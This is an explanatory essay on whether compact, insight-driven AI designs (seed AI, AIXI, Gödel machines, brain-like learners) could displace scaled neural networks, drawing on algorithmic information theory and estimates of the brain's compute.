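# Whether compact, insight-driven AI designs could still displace scaled trained networks

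## What a compact design would be, and why the question is still open

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks. Companies train them on much of the text that people have written, in data centres full of specialised chips, and much of their progress has come from spending more on data and chips. A compact design would need little computation to train and run, and would owe its power to a better learning or reasoning algorithm. Nobody has yet built one that approaches human ability across the full range of tasks. Early writers on AI risk expected the first machine smarter than people to look roughly like this, a modest program in somebody's basement, and a few researchers still expect such a design to displace the large networks. If it did, the power to build very advanced AI would spread from a few rich firms to thousands of small groups. Much of today's safety work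 might not apply to the new design, because it assumes today's kind of model.

### How the large networks work

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are its parameters. Training sets them automatically. The program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Inference is the later stage, in which people use the trained network to produce answers and its parameters normally stay fixed.

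Nearly all LLMs are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer treats a passage as a row of tokens and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token with information from other tokens, in proportions the network computes for each passage, then passes the result through a small network. During training, chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which is a large part of why the architecture scaled so well.

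Engineers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. As a rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Inference takes only about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a network that needed a data centre to train can answer a question on a few chips. A compact design has to use little compute for both training and inference.

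### The seed AI

The older picture starts from an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to start one deliberately. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed doing this with a "seed AI", an initial program able to improve its own design, with each version better at making the next. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

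Compound interest illustrates the reasoning behind it. If a bond pays a fixed sum each year and its owner spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = m·t. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the growth rate depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, so growth is exponential. Yudkowsky argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) that human history resembles a half-closed version of this loop, because brains produced science and science produced more science, but people did not use it to redesign the brain. He argued that a seed AI would close the loop by using what it produced to redesign itself.

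Yudkowsky was clear that an AI able to improve itself would not necessarily keep improving. An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can speed itself up once but then has no further improvements to make. EURISKO, an early program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement before it stalled. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The corresponding quantity for an AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky guessed that the ability needed to get above 1 was well beyond that of a better compiler and well short of that of many sped-up copies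 of John von Neumann doing computer science, but admitted that the guess rested mostly on ignorance.

This argument does not require small hardware. That expectation came from a separate belief that intelligence is mainly a matter of knowing the right algorithm. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "primarily a software problem which will require new insight". In a comment during the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected a mind about as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. His reasons were that evolution had designed the brain clumsily and had to work with very slow neurons. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

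In a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a "box in a basement" could outrun the whole world economy only if a great many powerful design insights were still undiscovered. Yudkowsky answered that "you just need one or two". In his scenario, a small team would take the key insights, build the AI, and let it absorb the world's accumulated knowledge from the Internet. The blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) offers Bayes nets as the model of such an insight. Bayes nets are diagrams of which facts depend directly on which others that let a program reason about probabilities without listing every combination of facts.

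The seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 2002, a starting system that would improve itself, was less simple than people now remember. He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind all intelligence, and argued that a mind needs many specialised parts working together. Self-improvement would help only once those parts together already produced some intelligence. The seed was supposed to be small compared with a human mind, but building it would still take serious engineering.

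### Scale came first

The field instead came to scale up trained networks, an approach with roots in the 1950s. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article from the news site Transformer, traces it back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a brain-inspired program that adjusted its own connections. By 1971 most of the field had dropped the approach in favour of hand-written rules, but it returned with larger computers. In 2012 a network named AlexNet started the modern boom in deep learning. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a blog post that scores the two debaters' predictions, AlexNet's most important feature was code that ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a far bigger network in about a week. From then until 2020, the compute researchers used for training runs doubled about every six months. The computer scientist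 Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods plus more computation usually beat built-in human knowledge, became close to common sense in the field.

By late 2026, scaled networks lead by a wide margin. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and describes current models as able to do many long, complicated tasks without supervision. Much of their recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use comes from a later stage of training in which a model attempts programming problems or mathematical proofs, a program checks the answers, and the training process adjusts the model before it tries again. Most of the models' knowledge still comes from the earlier training on text.

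*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* readily sides with Hanson on the role of compute, arguing that anyone who had believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have found the next decade astonishing. That seems right. The post quotes Yudkowsky's later reply that the reliance on huge compute reflects the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". This reply is logically sound, even if it sounds like an excuse, because researchers could have found the compute-heavy design first even if compact ones exist. One commenter under the post asked whether a shipment of modern chips or the 2017 transformer paper would have helped the researchers of 2008 more, and leaned towards the paper. The history of deep learning is therefore strong evidence that the decisive insights are hard to find, but only weak evidence that there are none.

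### Four properties that come apart

The older picture is hard to judge partly because it combines four properties. The AI would be cheap to train and run, and short to describe, with a moderate amount of code built around a few ideas. It would also be legible, meaning that people could read how it reaches its outputs and what it aims at, and it would improve itself. Legibility was partly a hope about how careful builders ought to proceed. In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted a safe seed AI to prove each change to itself correct before making it, which is hard to imagine if neither people nor the AI itself can read how it works.

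Existing systems have these properties in almost any mixture. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017, was short to describe, but it was opaque and took a lot of computing to train. Its recipe fits on a few pages. The program is given the rules of a game, a network that rates positions and suggests moves, and a procedure for searching ahead. It then plays against itself and trains the network on the results. With that one recipe it beat the leading specialised programs, including the chess engine Stockfish, without studying human games. But DeepMind used about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games, and a reader can learn nothing about chess from the resulting parameters. AlphaZero also did not improve itself in the seed AI sense, since it changed only its parameters and not its method of learning.

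Hand-written expert systems are close to the reverse. In the 1970s, as *Transformer* recounts, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Such a program needed hardly any computation, and anyone could follow its reasoning. But it was narrow and brittle, because it left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Lenat's later project, Cyc, took the same idea to an extreme, with a claimed 25 million hand-entered statements about the world. People can still audit its conclusions, but according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, machine learning surpasses it at basically everything. Cyc is a useful case because it is legible but very far from compact.

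Some methods fall between these extremes. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes the view that programs which learn decision trees or Bayesian networks are much easier to inspect than neural networks. But this view compares kinds of method, and most readers couldn't understand a decision tree with a million branches either.

The human brain is specified by a small genome and runs on very little power, but nobody can read an adult brain. In 2011 Yudkowsky called it the "key piece of incomprehensible software" in the whole discussion. A short learning procedure can produce a system this hard to read because the procedure describes only how the system learns. Most of what the finished system knows comes from its experience, and that knowledge can be as large and complicated as the world it learned from. Likewise, the code that defines a transformer is short, but training an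 LLM produces hundreds of billions of parameters. Short code therefore does little to distinguish a compact design from a scaled network.

Self-improvement is also independent of the other properties. EURISKO could improve itself but was weak, and humans became quite capable without being able to rewrite their own neural circuitry. The heads of the leading AI companies now say they intend to build systems that recursively improve themselves, and they plan to use LLMs, which are neither cheap nor legible.

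Here, a "compact" design means only one whose algorithm lets it train and run with little compute. An argument that such a design exists is not, by itself, a reason to expect that people could understand how it works or that it would rewrite itself.

### Who still expects one

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on what he calls brain-like AI, makes the most developed current case for a return to compact designs. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack, and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. His test for real general intelligence is whether an AI can write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human stepping in. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will ever manage this, however much their makers refine them, and guesses that the right algorithm could reach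 human level after training from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. By his estimate, that would take a thousandth or less of the training compute that LLMs used in 2022. He states both claims there more than he defends them. He also estimates that probably over 95% of people in AI safety and governance see LLMs as a smooth path to superintelligence, so by his own count this is a minority view.

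Byrnes keeps the older picture's view that AI would need only small hardware and a few insights, but he drops much of the rest. He expects AI to reach superintelligence abruptly even if it does no research on itself, because little work would remain once the core algorithm was found. He doesn't claim that the system would be easy to understand. It would start from random settings and learn for itself, much as he thinks the cortex does, and he expects it to be harder to align than an LLM.

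Some critics of LLMs are looking for a new paradigm, a family of methods with a different core learning algorithm, but not obviously for one that needs less data or computing power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaZero, have each raised over a billion dollars for companies that pursue different ways of learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the coming period to interviewers as a return to research, "just with big computers". Start-ups that build world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change, say they need far more data than they have. A successful new paradigm could therefore need as much data and computing power as the current one.

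Against Byrnes stand three views that are worth keeping apart:

- Scaled networks will reach general intelligence before any rival is ready, which Transformer considers increasingly likely.
- If scaled networks stall, AI agents built on them will find the next design, so it will continue the present line of progress from wherever they left off.
- No such design exists, because intelligence is a heap of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and progress comes, as Hanson put it in 2011, from "the slow accumulation of improvement over time".

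People who hold the last view often add that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found a compact design by now. Byrnes replied in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis had carried a million-dollar prize for years and was still unsolved, so a hard idea can go unfound for a long time, even if it may look simple afterwards. He puts more weight on the brain's learning algorithm, which plainly works but which decades of well-funded research have failed to explain. On whether AI agents will find the next design, he expects LLMs to help only in the way that search engines and other earlier research tools have.

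## What mathematics says about small general learners

Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is a guess about what researchers will one day find. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied the better-defined question of whether a learner with a very short description could learn any pattern. The answer depends almost entirely on whether they count computing time.

### Perfect learners that nobody can run

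In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction that takes only a few sentences to describe. It treats every possible computer program as a theory of where the data come from. A program of l bits gets the weight 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves its weight. The method discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far, then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

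This method, Solomonoff induction, needs very little data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures error by log loss, which is −log₂ p bits for a predictor that gave probability p to what happened. The weighted mixture is a sum that includes every theory, so it gives any stretch of data at least 2^(−l) times the probability that an l-bit theory gives it. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss exceeds that theory's by at most l bits, however long the data run. If the true theory is 100 bits long, the mixture therefore loses at most 100 bits more than a predictor that used the true theory from the start.

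The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. His agent, AIXI, treats its surroundings as an unknown program q that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it, AIXI gives each possible way of behaving, p, the value

V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(p, q)

The sum runs over every program q that fits the history so far, ℓ(q) is the length of q, and R(p, q) is the total future reward p would collect if q were the real environment. AIXI then takes the next action of the highest-scoring p. The definition has no separate parts for vision, language or logic. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these abilities would emerge wherever they helped earn reward, much as chemistry emerges from simple physical laws.

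No computer can carry out either method. The weights depend on which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce the right output rather than run forever, and no program can determine that in every case. At best, a computer can produce a series of approximations that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, with no way to detect when it has settled.

AIXI has a second problem that unlimited computing would not solve. The length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because a translator of fixed length converts one language into another and shifts every length by at most a constant. But it can ruin an agent's behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs languages in which AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then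 keeps to the routine as long as it expects even a little reward from it, so it never learns that this belief is false. The routine can be almost any computable behaviour, including a useless one. Extra exploration eases the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. Still, AIXI's one-line formula is poor evidence that intelligence is simple, because the agent's performance depends partly on the choice of language, which the formula leaves out.

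### What it costs to search for a short program

Even if nobody can weigh all programs, a machine may be able to search for a good one. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin stated that for any problem whose answers are quick to check, a single algorithm solves it as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. The algorithm, now known as Levin search, runs all programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. It checks their outputs and stops at the first correct answer. If some l-bit program can produce a correct answer and have it checked in t steps total, the search needs at most about 2^l · t steps.

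Suppose the right program needs a million steps, including the check. If it is 20 bits long, 2^20 is about a million, so the search takes about 10^12 steps. A processor that does a billion steps a second finishes in under 20 minutes. If the program is 100 bits long, which is only about a dozen characters of text, 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30 and the search takes about 10^36 steps. At 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, that would take about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could find programs only about ten bits longer in the same time.

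A Solomonoff predictor needs at most 100 bits of data to make up for not knowing a 100-bit program, but a searcher can need 2^100 times the program's running time to find it. Each extra bit of program length adds at most one bit to the data needed, but can double the computation.

That is how long a blind search takes, however, and practical methods do not search blindly. One descendant of Levin search, which reuses pieces of its earlier solutions, learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. Neural network training is even further from blind search, because it uses errors to guide its adjustments and can set billions of parameters without trying the combinations one by one. Levin's bound also covers only the time needed to find a program. Once found, a 100-bit program runs in its own t steps, so a compact design could need little computation to run and still be very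 hard to discover.

Hutter used a similar search to build AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run. By a formal measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent of up to l bits that takes up to t steps per action, provided a proof of limited length shows that the other agent never overestimates its own expected reward. Its code is very short and grows only with the logarithm of these limits. But each action takes about 2^l · t steps, after a set-up stage that tries every possible proof up to the length limit. If the best agent were a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes, the factor 2^l would have more than 300,000 digits, which makes the computation impossible in practice.

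### Escaping the factor by proof

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, managed to remove the factor 2^l, at a price. The algorithm takes a precisely specified problem and divides its time among three processes:

- One process gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs, looking for any which shows that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit.
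- Another 10% goes to calculating what those time limits amount to for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the best limit found so far.

For any program p with such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit for p, s(x) is the time it takes to calculate that limit, and d and c are constants that do not depend on x. If a much faster way to multiply large matrices exists and has a proof, this algorithm will eventually match it to within a factor of five, even if no person ever discovers it.

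The constant c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, c exceeds 10^300 steps. Hutter admits that these constants seem to rule out direct use, and presents the result partly as a warning about notation that hides constants. He also proves that, among programs that provably solve a problem, one can be both about as short as any other and, apart from the constants, about as fast. That claim about speed applies to inputs so enormous that c no longer matters.

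Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, tried to get rid of the constants by letting the searcher rewrite itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the result, which is the nearest thing in mathematics to Yudkowsky's seed AI. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its goal and its assumptions about the environment. It switches to new code only when the searcher finds a proof that switching now would serve the goal better than continuing to search. The new code may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Since "continuing to search" covers every rewrite the machine might find later, a proven switch is better than waiting for another one.

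Schmidhuber points out that the methods of Levin and Hutter have unavoidable constant slowdowns, typically far above 10^1000, while a Gödel machine could in principle escape them by proving that rewrites of its own code are useful. But its first proof searcher is itself a form of Levin search, so it may face a similar slowdown before it finds its first useful rewrite. It must also ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, since engineers adopted the transformer because it did better in experiments, without a proof that it would. The machine's axioms can include probability theory, which would let it reason about experiments, but it would still need a proof that a rewrite's expected benefit is positive.

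### Legg's theorem

So far the obstacle has been computing time. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a simple program could be a universal predictor with unlimited time, memory and data. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads any finite opening of a sequence and always outputs a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

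The theorem is that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity greater than n − c, where c is a constant that does not depend on n.

The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's next guess. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns the sequence. Yet a program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be much below n. Guessing with probabilities does not help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. According to Sterkenburg, the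 philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 to show that no computable method of prediction can be universal.

The theorem is a weaker objection to compact designs than it first looks, because it concerns only the length of the code, and code takes little storage. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can handle every sequence of complexity up to n, so about 125 kilobytes would cover every sequence of complexity up to a million bits. That predictor is hopeless in practice because it has to run all the programs of up to a million bits in parallel.

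Another of Legg's results shows the same point more clearly. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, that matches the data. It can fail only on sequences that take an enormous amount of computation to generate. But by the hundredth bit, it may need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make a single prediction.

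Legg's paper briefly covers the version of the theorem that does count against learners that need little computation. The proof still works if "complexity" includes running time, since flipping a bit takes almost no computation. Any short, fast predictor will therefore fail completely on some sequence that a program nearly as short and fast can generate, so no such predictor can learn even all the sequences that short, fast programs produce.

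Legg also shows that in any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, no proof can establish that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor. The program would need only about log n bits to specify n, so the predictor would have a far shorter description than the main theorem allows. Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 and concludes that work on very general predictors must become mainly experimental. The history of deep learning fits that conclusion. But the limit applies only to guarantees about every sequence up to a given complexity, so narrower guarantees, such as those that might reassure someone about a particular self-modification, may still be provable.

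### A narrower world

In practice, nobody needs to learn every sequence. Legg's troublesome sequence is constructed only to defeat one particular predictor, unlike data from natural processes such as the weather. The real world is highly structured: objects persist, causes mostly act on what is near them, and the same patterns recur. A learner that assumes this structure from the start could need far fewer resources than one prepared for anything. Legg ends by suggesting something similar, which is to restrict both the sequences and the predictors and ask how quickly a predictor learns. Sterkenburg also restates a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learning method must favour some patterns over others and will fail where its assumptions are wrong.

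Researchers made AIXI usable by narrowing it. A version called MC-AIXI-CTW replaced the set of all programs with a data-compression method that predicts from recent history, and replaced exhaustive planning with random sampling. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. In 2012 he thought it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games this way. By 2015 DeepMind had used a single method to train neural networks on dozens of them.

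The reply wrongly assumes that a structured world must take little computation to learn. Hutter gives the example of RSA, a widely used method of encryption. The program that encrypts a message is short and fast. A short rule can also decrypt the message from public information, by finding the prime factors of the public key and then decoding. AIXI would need very little data to learn that rule, but for large enough keys no known method on ordinary computers can find the factors in a reasonable time. A world can therefore run on simple, fast rules and still contain patterns that no known learner can pick up with little computation. Simple laws of physics do not rule out such patterns, since encrypted messages are part of the physical world.

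Hutter also worried that evolution had already done an enormous search and stored the results in the genes. If so, "Intelligence could be something complicated", and a learner built from a short formula would lack its most important part. However, the genome's small size limits how much evolution could have stored there.

The mathematics rules out a simple, low-compute learner that works for everything, but it does not rule out a fairly simple, low-compute learner that works for our world and has some of the world's regularities built in. Proving whether such a learner can exist would first require a precise description of which patterns the world contains, which nobody has.

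## The human brain as evidence that far less compute can suffice

Many researchers point to the human brain as an existing example of a learner that needs far less compute. It runs on about 20 watts and learns from a few decades of experience. They reason that if brain tissue can do this, some algorithm can too, and a programmer could in principle write it down.

### One design, many skills

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes starts from the genome, which is rather small but has to hold all the instructions for building a brain. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate that the brain's learning algorithm takes up at most about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The whole genome is several times larger, with roughly three billion letters at two bits each, but much of it has no known function. By comparison, GPT-3's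 parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome is too small to list their strengths one by one, and learning has to set most of them.

Byrnes then compares people with chimpanzees. The two lineages split only six or seven million years ago, which left little time for evolution to redesign the brain. Yet humans, without further changes to their brains, went on to develop farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with surviving on the African savannah. People also get much better at steering an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without any evolutionary change. Byrnes concludes that one general learning algorithm accounts for most of these abilities.

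He places that algorithm in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes the cortex as about 100 million copies of a unit with roughly six layers of neurons, and says the copies all start from random settings and learn in much the same way. Nobody knows how the unit works, and dozens of theories about what each layer does contradict each other. The argument doesn't depend on a uniform cortex, since the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome anyway. A uniform cortex would mainly reduce the number of separate ideas researchers have to discover.

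A learner with a short recipe can still need an enormous amount of computing, as AlphaZero did. So the argument also needs an estimate of how much computing the brain does.

### How fast the brain computes

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

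Carlsmith puts most weight on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He expects learning to fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, though he is less sure of this. He thinks the brain's other chemical signals add little because they are mostly slower or less precise.

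Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But he assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more than that. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's signals gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because those networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires.

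Another method uses physics to set an upper limit, based on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit and the energy available to the brain. The last method, which Carlsmith barely explores, uses the rate at which parts of the brain communicate. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21.

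These figures estimate how much compute is enough, and the minimum could be much lower. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not how few a better engineer would need. He also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates.

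Later estimates are close to his range. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and graphics chips, estimated that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second, equivalent to perhaps 10^16 FLOP per second on current chips.

### A lifetime of computing and a training run

A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Carlsmith's full range gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

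Training GPT-3 took about a third of the central lifetime figure. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes, according to the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, according to a *New York Times* count cited in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's models took less compute than many people assumed. In December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often much less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the strongest models may have used more, and uses a figure of about 3 × 10^26 for one of them.

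On the central estimate, the largest runs use about a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime, and many Claude models use less than a hundred times as much. If the brain's compute is at the top of Carlsmith's range, those Claude models used no more than a person does. The gap is probably real, but the uncertainty about the brain's compute is nearly as large as the gap. The comparison is also rough, because an LLM learns something about almost every subject while a person masters one or two, and a person can still do things that LLMs can't.

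Matching the brain's efficiency would not by itself let a hobbyist build human-level AI at home. A graphics chip that does 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 300 years to do 10^24 FLOP. A thousand such chips would need about four months, and many companies and universities could afford that many.

Byrnes goes much further, guessing that one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute that LLMs used in 2022 would suffice. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of that year, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A card running at 10^14 FLOP per second would do a thousandth of that, 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, in about ten months, or in about two years at the speeds that training usually reaches in practice.

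This budget, spread over a billion seconds of human experience, allows only 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a quarter of the low end of Carlsmith's range. Either imitating the brain's useful work takes much less compute than Carlsmith thinks, or the new algorithm would have to be more efficient than the brain. Byrnes bases the guess on his own views about what the brain computes, so the brain's existence alone is not enough to support it.

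### Data is where the brain clearly wins

A child hears very roughly ten million words a year, or about 100 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 trained on 3,000 times that number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion, or 150,000 times the child's total.

A child's brain does far more computing per word than GPT-3 did in training. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a ten-year-old's brain has done about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 × 10^15 for every word heard. GPT-3's training took about 10^12 per token. The child heard 3,000 times fewer words but did 3,000 times more computing per word, so the two totals are almost the same. Most of the child's computing went on seeing and moving, so the close match doesn't mean much. Still, the brain is much stronger evidence that a learner can manage with little data than that it can manage with little computation, and a compact design has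 to manage with little computation.

Driving shows a similar contrast. The Transformer article on alternatives to scaling notes that a teenager in Florida can get a licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, perhaps 1,500 miles, while Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. This comparison overstates the difference, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move, and many of Waymo's miles were ordinary trips rather than practice the software needed.

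### Evolution's head start

Hutter's worry about evolution applies to the lifetime sum too, since perhaps hundreds of millions of years of evolution should count as training.

Evolution can pass only about 125 megabytes of information to each child through the genome, while a trained LLM has hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Those megabytes could hold a good learning algorithm and some useful biases, but not much knowledge of the world. An AI developer who had the algorithm would not need to repeat evolution for each new system.

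The algorithm would still be hard to find. Levin's blind search was already hopeless at 100 bits, and the genome could encode a program ten million times that long. Researchers can do better by studying the brain directly, but they have not found the algorithm yet. So although evolution's head start gives little reason to doubt that a compact design exists, it gives good reason to doubt that people will find one soon.

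Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may not be better learners in general, only better at learning what matters in the human world. Babies a few minutes old already prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. Such biases help with learning about other people but not with predicting how a protein folds. Byrnes would answer, fairly, that people did work out proteins, and rockets too. Most of the work people want from AI is also human work. But if the brain depends on dozens of such biases, a builder would have to find all of them or good substitutes, and the core of intelligence would be less simple than Byrnes hopes.

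Cannell doubts the comparison with chimpanzees. He thinks the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, somewhat larger and with a longer childhood, and that people without culture would be little smarter than apes. No single person invented farming or science. If he is right, the step from chimpanzee to human came partly from scale and partly from shared knowledge, so it looks more like the history of LLMs than the discovery of a new algorithm. This doesn't change the estimate of lifetime compute, because a child today absorbs that culture within the same 10^24 FLOP, and an AI could read it too.

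### Is the brain already near the limit?

Yudkowsky has long thought the brain is poorly designed. In passages quoted by Cannell, Yudkowsky estimates that its computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit and expects its software to be less than 1% efficient. Cannell disagrees with both claims.

Cannell's argument about hardware concerns energy. If the brain does 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each uses about 10^-13 joules. A millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for ordinary hardware to work reliably. He may well be right, but this has little bearing on compact designs. Energy efficiency depends on how much energy each operation uses, and algorithmic efficiency depends on how many operations a learner needs, so even perfectly energy-efficient hardware can run a very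 inefficient algorithm.

Yudkowsky also argues that some tasks that take a huge number of parallel operations should take far fewer sequential ones. Neurons are so slow that the brain can perform only about 100 sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform a billion. Cannell replies that a chip working through one instruction at a time would waste nearly all of its 100 billion transistors, and that modern AI succeeded on highly parallel hardware. His reply counts against a purely sequential design, but it doesn't rule out a design that mixes sequential and parallel computation and needs fewer operations than the brain.

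Cannell's better argument is that a radically superior algorithm must be rare and very hard to find, because distant branches of the animal kingdom repeatedly arrived at similar solutions over half a billion years, and AI researchers then arrived at them too, in the form of neural networks. He thinks each year of smooth progress makes such an algorithm less likely. He says he has found room for perhaps "a few OOM improvement", meaning a few factors of ten, but thinks powerful AI would need much of that just to get started.

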